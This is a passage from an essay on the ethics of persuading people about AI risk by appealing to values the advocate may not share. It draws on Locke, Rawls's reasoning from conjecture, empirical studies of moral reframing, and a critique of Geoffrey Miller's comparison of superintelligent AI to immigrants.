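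Keith Dowding, a political theorist, would object that the speaker doesn't accept the first premise himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dowding's conditions for ideal democratic persuasion rule out appeals to reasons the persuader doesn't accept or emotions he doesn't share. These conditions would rule out much moral reframing by outsiders, but they seem too strict. Suppose a doctor who eats pork tells an observant Jewish patient that a capsule contains pork gelatine, and offers her a different one. He has given her a reason he doesn't accept for himself, and she would rightly feel that he had taken her seriously. Her beliefs make it a good reason for her, whether or not he shares them.

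It is harder for the believer to check the facts about AI than for the patient to check the label on a capsule. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and experts disagree about whether anyone could control one, so most listeners will have to decide whom to trust. An advocate who wants to respect them should tell them that experts disagree, and about what, because without that information they can't really check the second premise.

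John Locke described this way of arguing in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, published at the end of the seventeenth century. He wrote that pressing someone with consequences drawn from her own principles or concessions was already known as an argument *ad hominem*, or "to the person". People now use the phrase mainly for personal attacks, but Locke meant nothing insulting by it. He did think such arguments prove little. If you show me that my opinion conflicts with my principles, you haven't shown that yours is right, because my principles may be wrong. Locke thought people learned something only from arguments based on evidence about the matter itself.

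A reframed argument about AI usually takes its moral premise from the listener, as in Locke's *ad hominem* argument, but it needs evidence for its factual premise. A long appeal to stewardship, for example, can't make up for offering little evidence on whether superintelligence is dangerous.

### Values as levers

Claudia Mills, another philosopher in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey, writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". A bad reason will do as well as a good one if it persuades the listener. This is a serious objection to moral reframing, because researchers have mostly judged the technique by whether it persuades people. An advocate who reads those experiments to find out which words work on conservatives is looking for what Mills calls causal levers.

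A common defence is that every argument has to appeal to some value, so the speaker may as well choose one that works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example to answer a similar defence of "nudges", small changes in how officials or companies present a choice. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival for a job off the train just before the doors close. Likewise, an advocate has to appeal to some value, but he is still responsible for the one he chooses.

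A better answer is for the advocate to choose in two steps. He first discards every argument that he doesn't think gives this audience a good reason, then picks the most persuasive of the rest. This should satisfy Klenk, who accepts that people may try to be effective and objects only when giving reasons plays no decisive part in how they choose. A campaign that runs the most popular of 18 messages has skipped the first step, unless somebody had already checked that all 18 give the audience a good reason.

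### Guessing what people value

The respect argument depends on the listener holding the value. An advocate who guesses it from her party or church may be addressing a stereotype. Reinero and colleagues found that most conservatives, like most liberals, put care first, and that messages based on wrongly guessed values could backfire.

People might learn to guess better which arguments will change someone's mind. Selterman, Welker and Duong (2025), in *Moral reframing accuracy is enhanced through an educational intervention*, tested an online course called Perspectives, which teaches moral foundations theory along with other lessons on disagreement. Students took a six-question quiz. Each question described a liberal or a conservative and their opinion, then asked which of four arguments would be the most effective moral argument for changing that person's mind.

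In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned university classes to take the course immediately or to wait. Students who had taken it answered 61% of the questions correctly, while those still waiting answered 49% correctly. The improvement was about the same for liberals and conservatives. The analysis covered only 320 of the 775 students, mainly because many never completed the quiz. In the second study, 300 students took the quiz before and after the course, and their average rose from 3.4 to 4.1 correct answers. This study had no control group, so some of that gain may have come from practice. Two of the three researchers work for the institute that makes the course.

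These results show that students can learn what the course teaches, but not that they became better at judging what anyone values, because Selterman and colleagues took the correct answers from the lesson. When a question was about a conservative, the correct answer appealed to loyalty or purity, and an appeal to compassion was marked wrong. If Reinero and colleagues are right, a student could have lost marks for understanding a typical conservative very well.

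Before the course, Republicans in the second study averaged 2.5 correct answers and Democrats 3.5. Half the questions were about how to persuade a conservative, which Republicans should know something about. The study included only about 36 Republicans, and the researchers don't report scores for the two kinds of question separately, so Republicans may have been worse at the questions about liberals. But the low scores could also mean that the answer key didn't describe real conservatives very well.

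Advocates can avoid much of this problem by asking people what they value, as the abortion canvassers did. Speakers can't ask everyone in a large audience, but they can rely on what the group has publicly said about itself. People who attend a National Conservatism conference have revealed far more about their values than people who merely vote Republican. Speakers can also state the value as a condition ("if you believe that the world belongs to God ..."), so that listeners who don't believe it know the argument isn't meant for them.

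### Strengthening values the advocate thinks are wrong

A speaker may strengthen a value each time he appeals to it. If a progressive thinks national pride leads to wars, she has a reason not to encourage it, even to win support for a treaty. This objection applies even when the argument is sound and the listener holds the value.

Noggle's account covers some of these cases. In a footnote, he explains that people rarely have ideal beliefs, desires or emotions, so manipulation includes trying to make them fall further short of the ideal. An advocate who deliberately inflames a prejudice is therefore manipulating his listeners, even though they were already prejudiced. Noggle's definition doesn't clearly apply to an advocate who only foresees that the prejudice may grow, because he isn't trying to strengthen it. Marcia Baron's account might apply, since she thinks someone can manipulate by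 aiming to get his way and being reckless about how he does it.

It is hard to know how often this happens, because experiments on moral reframing have mostly measured support for a policy or a candidate. Researchers would also have to measure listeners' values before and after the appeal. A single speech about stewardship is unlikely to change how religious anyone is, but a national campaign that linked AI with foreigners for several years might well affect how people see foreigners.

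The objection also applies to fewer cases than it seems to. An advocate can lack a value without thinking it mistaken. Someone who doesn't believe in God, for example, may be glad that other people feel a duty to protect creation. Since most people hold several values, the advocate can usually appeal to one he would be content to strengthen. If he can't find one, he should leave the argument to someone who can make it with a clear conscience.

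### A test case: AI systems as immigrants

Geoffrey Miller's comparison of superintelligent AIs with immigrants, in his speech to national conservatives, raises all these objections. Step by step, his argument runs like this:

1. A country should keep out newcomers who would take its citizens' jobs and don't share its traditions.
2. Superintelligent AIs would be newcomers of this kind.
3. So the country should keep out superintelligent AIs.
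4. The only way to keep them out is to stop anyone from developing them.
5. So everyone should stop developing them.

Miller could expect his audience to accept the first premise. The second carries most of the weight, and it makes several claims at once.

The claim about jobs is the strongest. Miller meant machines that could do any work a person can do, including new work the economy created. If such machines were also cheaper than people, few people could earn a living. In this respect they would be much worse than any immigrant. Unlike a machine, an immigrant holds one or two jobs and gives work to others by spending her wages on food, rent and haircuts.

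The claim about traditions is weaker because it depends on how companies train the machines. A company could build a superintelligence that defended Christianity and the American Constitution, and the first premise would then give no reason to keep it out. Miller's warning about numbers is partly right, since people can copy software far faster than any human population can grow, but each copy needs chips and electricity to run.

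The word "newcomers" is the weakest part of the comparison, because American companies are building these systems in American data centres and nothing has crossed a border. A listener who took the comparison literally might want to keep out Chinese AI and leave American AI alone. Another might welcome machines as a way to do without foreign workers.

The fourth premise is also doubtful, because a country could protect jobs by reserving them for people, as Josh Hawley proposed for drivers. To show that such laws would not be enough, Miller needs his separate argument that nobody could control a superintelligence.

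Taking the immigrants out of the argument is one way to see what the comparison contributes: "AI companies are trying to build machines that would do every job more cheaply than any person. People would have no way to earn a living, so we should stop them." This version keeps nearly all the evidence and appeals to self-reliance and the dignity of work, which conservatives also value. It shows that people's jobs would be in danger if the companies succeeded.

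The hostility disappears. Miller's remark about immigrants' birth rates applies a fear of particular people to software. The fear fits badly because a program doesn't decide to come to America and take someone's job; companies decide to build it. Paul similarly tried to turn Peter's disappointment about the picnic into anger at Mary.

Whether this makes Miller a manipulator depends on the account of manipulation. He told the audience that conservatives were quite right to want stronger borders, so he probably thought their fear was justified. If so, he wasn't manipulative on Noggle's early account, which judges a speaker by his own standards. A philosopher who judges him by whether the fear is justified will say he was manipulative if she thinks it isn't. On Klenk's account, it depends on whether Miller chose the comparison because it showed his listeners a reason or only because he expected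 it to work, and we can't tell which from the text of the speech.

Even if the speaker doesn't manipulate his audience, the comparison is also unfair to immigrants outside it. It presents them as a smaller version of a threat to civilization, much as the purity argument for health care presented uninsured people as diseased.

An experiment could test how much of the comparison's persuasive effect comes from hostility to immigrants. Researchers would give some conservatives Miller's comparison and others a version about a flood of cheap foreign goods, with the same facts about AI in both. If the two groups were equally persuaded, Miller could drop the immigrants without making the argument less persuasive. If the first group was more persuaded, the difference would probably come from feelings about immigrants.

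### When a reframed appeal is manipulative

The table applies the four accounts to things an advocate might do when arguing from other people's values. "Bypassing" includes views that manipulation damages reasoning.

| What the advocate does | Bypassing | Trickery | Pressure | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links AI to the listener's values with a claim he knows is false | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
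| Stirs up fear or anger that he knows doesn't fit the danger | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leaves out a fact because it would change the listener's mind | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Makes disagreement a betrayal of the group | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Usually |
| Gives a good reason, but only because it polls well | No | No | No | Yes |
| Gives what he thinks is a good reason for the listener, from a value he doesn't hold | No | Usually no | No | No |

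The first three are manipulative on most accounts, but an advocate could also do all three while arguing from his own values to people who share them. Reframing makes them more tempting, because he may not notice or mind a bad argument when it rests on a value he has never lived by.

The fourth is common in politics, and a speaker can do it without meaning to. A speaker who says "Patriots should worry about this" gives patriots something to consider, while one who says "No patriot could support this" threatens to exclude those who consider it and disagree.

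The last row has a "usually" because Noggle's account counts against an atheist who relies on a religious belief that he thinks is false.

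## Must advocates disclose the reasons that move them?

Geoffrey Miller gave a talk to national conservatives and also posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader there asked whether he really opposed atheism and transhumanism, which the reader thought would be surprising in a professor of evolutionary psychology. If he didn't, the reader said, it seemed "a bit disrespectful and manipulative" to talk as though he shared his audience's fear of atheism and genetic engineering.

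Miller replied that he had considered himself an atheist for several decades and was now an agnostic. He saw a slight chance that humans live in a computer simulation, whose makers would be much like gods to us. He did not object to genetic screening, or to gradual genetic selection that made people a little healthier or smarter, but he opposed transhumanism aimed at replacing humanity with machines. He thought many atheists in AI safety had been too dismissive of religion to get their message across to believers.

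This answers half of the complaint. In his talk, Miller attacked transhumanists but never mentioned genetic engineering, so his views on genes don't contradict what he said. The half about religion is harder to answer. He told a mostly Christian audience that AI developers were atheists with a "god-shaped hole in their souls", and did not mention that he had long been an atheist himself. He also wanted people to treat those developers as "apostates to our faith". He may have used "our" loosely to refer to the country's Judeo-Christian tradition, but many listeners would have taken him for a believer.

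An advocate doesn't have to give an audience every reason she has. But she shouldn't let people think she holds a belief she doesn't, and she should disclose any reason that would change what they decide to support.

### Lying, misleading and staying silent

A speaker lies if he says something he believes to be false in order to make someone believe it, and misleads if he says only true things but intends the listener to draw a false conclusion. In a story often told about Athanasius, a fourth-century bishop, pursuers who didn't recognise him asked whether Athanasius was nearby. He misled them by answering, truthfully, that Athanasius was not far away, and they hurried on.

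Suppose an atheist asks a congregation to support a ban on superintelligence. He lies if he begins "As a Christian ...", and he misleads if he talks about what "our faith" teaches. He stays silent about his own beliefs if he only explains what Genesis says about looking after the earth.

Jennifer Saul, a philosopher of language, argues that the choice between lying and misleading usually makes no moral difference, since the speaker is trying to create the same false belief either way. Many people think misleading is less wrong, because the listener draws the false conclusion herself and could have asked another question. But an audience at a political speech can't question the speaker about every pronoun, so Saul's view seems right there.

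Silence is harder to judge, because everybody leaves out most of what they believe. Leaving out a belief or an interest deceives people only if they have reason to expect the speaker to mention it. Patients expect a doctor who recommends a drug to disclose payments from its manufacturer, but passengers don't expect a pilot to disclose his religion. A congregation will probably assume that a guest who argues from Genesis believes in God, unless he says otherwise or they already know he is an outsider. An atheist's silence could therefore mislead them about as much as the words "our faith" would.

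### Reasoning from conjecture

The philosopher John Rawls thought that people could honestly argue from beliefs they don't hold, on one condition. He discussed this as part of his theory of public reason, which holds that citizens should justify their most important laws to one another with reasons all of them could accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, almost all supporters of this idea assume that people will disagree deeply about religion and morality even when they reason well. If such disagreement came only from ignorance or prejudice, it would be less clear why laws had to be acceptable to everyone and not simply correct.

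In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), Rawls describes two other ways of talking about politics. One is declaration, in which people explain how their own beliefs lead them to support a just constitution. A Christian might cite the parable of the Good Samaritan, for example, and then give political reasons for the same conclusion. The other is reasoning from conjecture, in which a speaker argues from what he thinks someone else believes. A non-believer might suggest to a religious person that God limits what believers may impose on others. He offers this as a ground for toleration that the religious person could accept, without himself claiming that it is true.

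Rawls requires conjecture to be "sincere and not manipulative". Speakers must openly explain what they intend and say that they do not assert the premises they are arguing from. Miller could have met this requirement in one sentence, by telling his audience that he was an agnostic but that people who believed in God had a further reason to oppose superintelligence.

Rawls had a narrower purpose than AI risk advocates. He wanted to show people that their religion or philosophy was compatible with constitutional democracy, not to win their votes for a particular treaty. But the case for openness is at least as strong for a campaigner, who has more to gain from pretending.

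Rawls considered and rejected the demand that people always reveal their deepest reasons, because citizens with different beliefs need reasons they can share. He allowed people to bring religious arguments into politics at any time, provided that in due course they also gave political reasons that were sufficient on their own. He thought the abolitionists and the civil rights movement had done this, however religious their language was. A pastor who opposes superintelligence could easily do the same, since people of every religion and none have reason to want to stay alive and govern themselves.

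Rawls gives less support to a campaign that prepares a separate case for every group. He wrote that "giving justifications to particular persons and groups here and there until all are covered" does not produce a justification that all citizens share. On his view, an advocate could speak to Baptists about stewardship and to trade unionists about wages, but she would also need a case she could make to both.

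### When honesty looks like pretence

Rawls wrote only a few paragraphs about conjecture. Schwartzman developed the idea in *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (2012) and defended it against three objections: that the speaker is insincere, that he imposes his own culture on others, and that he has no authority to interpret their beliefs.

Another philosopher, Baldwin Wong, proposes two conditions for doing it honestly. The speaker must disclose his actual beliefs and his purpose, and be willing to change his mind if the discussion gives him good reason to. Wong's example is Bernie Sanders's 2015 speech at Liberty University, an evangelical institution. Sanders presented himself as a secularised Jew, quoted the New Testament, and argued that Christians should see income inequality as one of the great moral issues of the time.

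Stevens and Clayton, in *Further Thoughts on Talking to the Unreasonable*, agree with Wong about what honest conjecture requires but doubt that listeners will recognise it. An outsider who interprets scripture may look biased, because everyone can see what conclusion he wants. He may also look arrogant if he tells lifelong believers that they have misunderstood their own religion. Some believers will dismiss even a good argument from him, because they defer to a religious authority or think that only someone who has lived the faith can understand it.

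Disclosure can make this worse. An atheist who says that he thinks a belief is false, but that it would support a treaty if it were true, has been completely honest. He may also sound as if he considers the belief silly and is putting up with it to get a signature.

Stevens and Clayton conclude that people who share the audience's faith should do most of the persuading, though they acknowledge that believers often denounce one another as heretics. They also say that which speakers would succeed is an empirical question, and they offer no experiment. Their advice fits the Future of Life Institute's decision to ask clergy to speak about AI. A priest who argues from his own beliefs has no difference of faith to disclose. But if a secular group writes his speech or pays for his campaign, his listeners would probably want to know, so recruiting a religious speaker doesn't always remove the need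 for disclosure.

Sanders's approach is probably the best available to an advocate with no such messenger. He stated his own position and then discussed a text that his audience knew well. Some listeners will still be suspicious of a speaker who does this, but they won't later discover that he misled them.

### Reasons as leverage

A speaker can use an argument that does not influence him without pretending that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religion and Political Theory* describes a citizen who wants to criminalize a practice because of a religious argument about natural law. He gives this argument to people who think as he does, and gives everyone else other arguments, both secular and religious, that he hopes will "leverage" them into agreeing.

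The philosopher Robert Audi sets a stricter standard. He holds that citizens who support a law for religious reasons should also be willing to offer adequate secular arguments for it, and that those arguments should motivate them to some extent. A believer who offers an adequate secular argument that doesn't motivate her meets only the first requirement.

Audi was writing about religious citizens, whereas many AI risk advocates are secular people speaking to believers. An atheist who opposes superintelligence because it might kill everyone has a secular reason that moves him, so Audi's standard doesn't stop him from adding an argument about Genesis. But the standard suggests a more general rule, that people should find the reasons they give at least somewhat persuasive. That rule would prohibit the argument about Genesis even if the atheist fully disclosed that it doesn't move him, and it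 seems too strict for the same reason that Dowding's conditions for democratic persuasion do.

*Motive Matters*, a paper on liberalism and insincerity, describes a man who opposes affirmative action because he dislikes Black people, and who would oppose it less, or not at all, if he didn't. Reasonable people disagree about affirmative action, so he could easily find a respectable argument to use in public. The paper holds that, because of his motive, he still wouldn't be taking part in public reasoning as a reasonable person would.

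An advocate who plays down her fear of extinction has a much better motive than this man, but in both cases refuting the stated argument would not change the speaker's mind. A listener might spend an hour explaining why Genesis permits people to build superintelligence, and then find that the advocate had never cared what Genesis permits. That wastes the listener's time even when nobody has lied, and the advocate can avoid it by saying at the start that her own reasons are different.

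Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier argue, by contrast, that citizens can justify a law to one another without sharing any reason for it, as long as each has a good enough reason of their own. Philosophers call this view convergence. A Catholic might support a ban on superintelligence to protect human dignity, a trade unionist to protect jobs, and an engineer because she doubts that anyone could control the machine. Gaus and Vallier would see no need for the three to agree on a reason.

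The Immanent Frame's *An ideal of conscientious engagement* says that citizens and legislators, whether religious or secular, have an obligation to do their best to find a rationale that their compatriots find persuasive. Moral reframing is one way to meet that obligation. It may also show goodwill, because learning another group's beliefs well enough to argue from them takes time, although a well-funded consultant could do it without goodwill.

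Under convergence, the engineer can point out the Catholic's reason without pretending to share it, but she has to believe it is a good reason for a Catholic.

Convergence is most convincing for a vote on a law that leaves little to interpret. Most laws change after they pass, and then people's reasons matter again. Suppose AI companies offered to guarantee every worker's income in return for permission to build superintelligence. The trade unionist might accept, but the engineer would not. If she had persuaded him to join the campaign by talking only about jobs, he could fairly feel that she should have mentioned her other reason.

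In a talk on judicial decisions, Schwartzman raises a similar question about judges, asking whether they have a duty to be sincere or candid. A sincere judge believes the reasons she gives, while a fully candid one also reveals any others that influenced her. The case for candour from judges is strong because people have to obey their rulings and lawyers rely on the written reasons to predict the next case. Listeners can ignore an advocate, however, so complete candour seems too much to expect of her, though sincerity is a fair minimum.

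### Four ways to offer a reason

The table arranges these judgements from the least troubling case to the most.

| The speaker's relation to the reason | Example | What the speaker owes the audience |
|---|---|---|
| Shares it, and would find it decisive | A Christian opposes superintelligence because people must not gamble with God's creation | Nothing more about motives |
| Shares it, but cares more about another reason | A parent dislikes what chatbots do to children, but campaigns mainly because she fears extinction | The main reason, if someone asks or if it would lead her to want a different policy |
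| Does not share it, and says so | An atheist begins "If you believe that God entrusted the earth to us ..." | A serious effort to get the belief right |
| Does not share it, but presents it as their own | An atheist speaks of "our duty to God" | An honest correction, since the audience has a false belief about the speaker |

The most common case, and the hardest to judge, is the parent who campaigns on child safety but is also moved by the risk of extinction. If companies made chatbots completely safe for children, parents who had joined her campaign for that reason would have what they wanted, but she would keep campaigning. The more her demands go beyond what child safety supports, the more her listeners need to know about her worry about extinction. She can leave it out if she asks only for a law on children's chatbots, but not if she asks for an international ban on superintelligence,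 which child safety doesn't come close to justifying.

People can also be wrong about which of their reasons is decisive, and the decisive reason may change. Feinberg and Willer suggested in 2015 that advocates who argue from the other side's values might soften towards those values or come to accept them. An argument that an advocate first offered conditionally, with "if you believe", may after a few years become one of her own reasons.

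### Where the actual appeals fall

Different parts of Miller's talk belong at different points on this scale. He was entirely open about extinction and discussed it first, so listeners could not have thought his main worry was cheating at universities. He probably shares the concerns about education, work and marriage but gives them less weight. He mentioned that he advises a matchmaking company, so the audience knew he had an interest in one kind of AI for relationships. In the passage on religion, he came close to presenting a belief he didn't hold as his own.

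Another exchange under the talk may matter more than the one about Miller's religion. He had told the conference that people who know more about AI generally think it is more likely to cause human extinction. A reader objected that thousands of people at AI companies know a lot about AI and keep building it. Miller conceded that he should have said people who know more about AI *risks and AI safety*. That claim is much weaker evidence of danger, because people who already fear AI are more likely to study its risks. The audience could judge an argument about marriage for themselves but had to rely on Miller for what experts think, so he had a stronger duty to be exact about that than to describe his theology.

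AE Studio warned other advocates against "feigning allegiance" to conservatives. In *Making a conservative case for alignment*, it describes its own representatives as "conservative-leaning voices" and reports that Republicans were receptive when it approached them as "authentically in-group". If those descriptions are accurate, its representatives share its argument about preserving what earlier generations built. They may also share its argument about American leadership, but that is probably secondary for a company that does research to prevent a catastrophe. Outsiders can't check whether the representatives believe the first argument or whether the second is secondary to them.

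AE Studio also had a financial stake, because it does the kind of research it wanted the government to fund. It disclosed this to other advocates in its post, but the post doesn't make clear whether it also told lawmakers. Lawmakers needed to know, because few of them could judge the research themselves. A financial interest is a reason to get a second opinion, even though it doesn't make an argument worse.

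A speaker who leads with present harms is usually in the same position as the parent. Most people who fear extinction also care about jobs and children, so they can raise those concerns sincerely. The order of topics isn't a problem if the speaker eventually reaches her main reason. The sequence Engagious recommends includes future catastrophes, so anyone who hears the whole speech learns what worries her most.

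A short advertisement often stops after the first topic, which is fair if the law it asks people to support deals with the harm it describes. Public First Action's advertisement about Marsha Blackburn and children's online safety seems acceptable by this standard, since the law it mentioned was about children. An advertisement that used children's safety to win support for export controls on chips would mislead parents about what the law does.

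### What advocates are willing to do

Few people in Feinberg and Willer's 2015 experiments appealed to the other side's values without prompting. About a third of the liberals who wrote to persuade conservatives about same-sex marriage contradicted conservative values, for example by telling religious readers that their faith should play no part in the law. These participants were candid, but a religious conservative would probably not find that argument persuasive.

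When Feinberg and Willer showed new participants two finished texts, 20% of the liberals who recognised the reframed one as more persuasive still refused to use it, as did 6% of the conservatives who recognised this. The researchers thought these participants might object to the values in the text, but did not ask them.

Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked participants why they had chosen a liberal or a conservative message about the environment. Participants rated, on seven-point scales, how far they had chosen it to be true to their beliefs and how far because they thought it would work. Each extra point for authenticity raised the odds that a person had chosen the liberal message by about 53%, while each extra point for effectiveness lowered them by about 39%. Since people gave these ratings after choosing, some may have been justifying a choice they had made for another reason.

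The written comments suggest that some of them were. Of the 67 people who refused the conservative message, 26 explained why, and most wrote about its tone. They found it pushy or confrontational, and some expected conservatives to dislike it. Only some objected on principle, such as one who disliked its nationalism and found it "too disingenuous" even though it might work better in some communities.

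The discomfort was also mild. Participants rated how "dishonest", "impure" and "disgusted with myself" each message made them feel, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The highest average for any group was 1.32. People who chose the conservative message felt slightly less sincere and comfortable about it (3.09 on average) than they would have felt about the liberal one (3.27).

People who made the same choice had very different attitudes to their audience. One participant who chose the conservative message said that not being conservative "doesn't mean that I don't believe those things either", and so seems to share the values in it. Another chose it in the belief that conservatives cared nothing for the poor and probably applauded their suffering. This participant was using the values in the message to influence people he or she despised.

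Neither team let participants send the conservative message with a note saying they were liberal. The studies therefore show that many people would argue from values they may not hold, but not whether they would prefer to do so openly.

We also don't know whether an open version would persuade anyone. Some of the best evidence for moral reframing comes from the experiments on Scott Miller, the invented Democratic candidate who presented conservative values as his own. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla suggest that conservatives may have supported him because they thought he meant it. If so, an advocate who admits she doesn't hold the value should expect a smaller effect than those experiments found.

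### The case for saying it plainly

AI risk advocates have also argued among themselves about candour, but mostly about whether to hide what they think should happen to AI. In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, two founders of the AI company Conjecture, published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had met many people who wanted AGI development to stop but publicly supported milder measures. These people thought a halt was politically impossible and feared they would lose influence if they asked for one.

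Leahy and Alfour called this lying. They argue that people lie if they hide their beliefs in a way that predictably leaves others believing something false, whatever their intentions. This definition is broader than the usual one because it includes misleading people and some kinds of silence. But their complaint doesn't depend on calling it lying. If a senator concludes from an expert's testimony that safety tests would be enough, and the expert knew he would conclude this but believes it is false, the expert has misled him.

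They also thought the silence was bad strategy. Suppose 100 experts want a halt, but each will say so only after ten others have. Nobody speaks, so the idea looks extreme, and each expert takes the silence as proof that she was right to wait. Their silence helps create the political conditions they give as their excuse. If ten spoke first, the other 90 would follow.

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar argument in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He added that listeners notice how a speaker feels about her claim, so sounding embarrassed by the danger makes it seem embarrassing. Later that year he and Eliezer Yudkowsky published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By the time of Miller's talk, Joe Allen of Steve Bannon's *War Room* had interviewed Soares about extinction, which suggests that an advocate known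 for blunt warnings could get a hearing from populist conservatives.

One reply is that many advocates of milder policies weren't hiding anything. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, wrote in the same month as Leahy and Alfour that a well-enforced global pause would reduce the danger further if the world could agree on one, but he defended safety commitments by AI companies because he considered them more achievable. His example shows that advocates can state the policy they prefer while arguing for one they think they can get.

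Asking for less than you want is also an ordinary part of politics. Everyone knows that a union asking for a 5% pay rise would be happy with 10%. An advocate who wants a ban but supports a bill on safety testing doesn't deceive anyone merely by not mentioning the ban. She would deceive people if she said the bill would make superintelligence safe when she thinks it wouldn't.

The most practical objection is that plain warnings put people off. Miller met many people who were unconcerned about extinction, and Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about it ranked last. This is a good reason to begin with another concern, but a weaker reason never to mention extinction. Such warnings probably also put people off less now than in 2023. In 2026 Sanders and Greg Casar openly proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and the audiences that Engagious tested took catastrophe more seriously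 after hearing about a real incident.

The political theorist Judith Shklar gave another reason for reticence, arguing that democracies need some hypocrisy because people who disagree deeply have to live together. Her argument seems to justify hiding contempt. The participant who despised conservatives would have helped nobody by saying so in a message about pollution. Similarly, an atheist who tells a congregation that he doesn't share its faith needn't explain why he thinks it is false.

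Shklar's point doesn't excuse silence about the danger itself. Leahy and Alfour are right that people need to know how serious an advocate thinks the threat is and what she thinks would prevent it, because they are relying on her judgement. They have much less need to know which moral value first made her care. A progressive who expects superintelligence to kill everyone should tell conservatives so. She can then argue from self-reliance or love of country without explaining that concern for global poverty led her to the subject.
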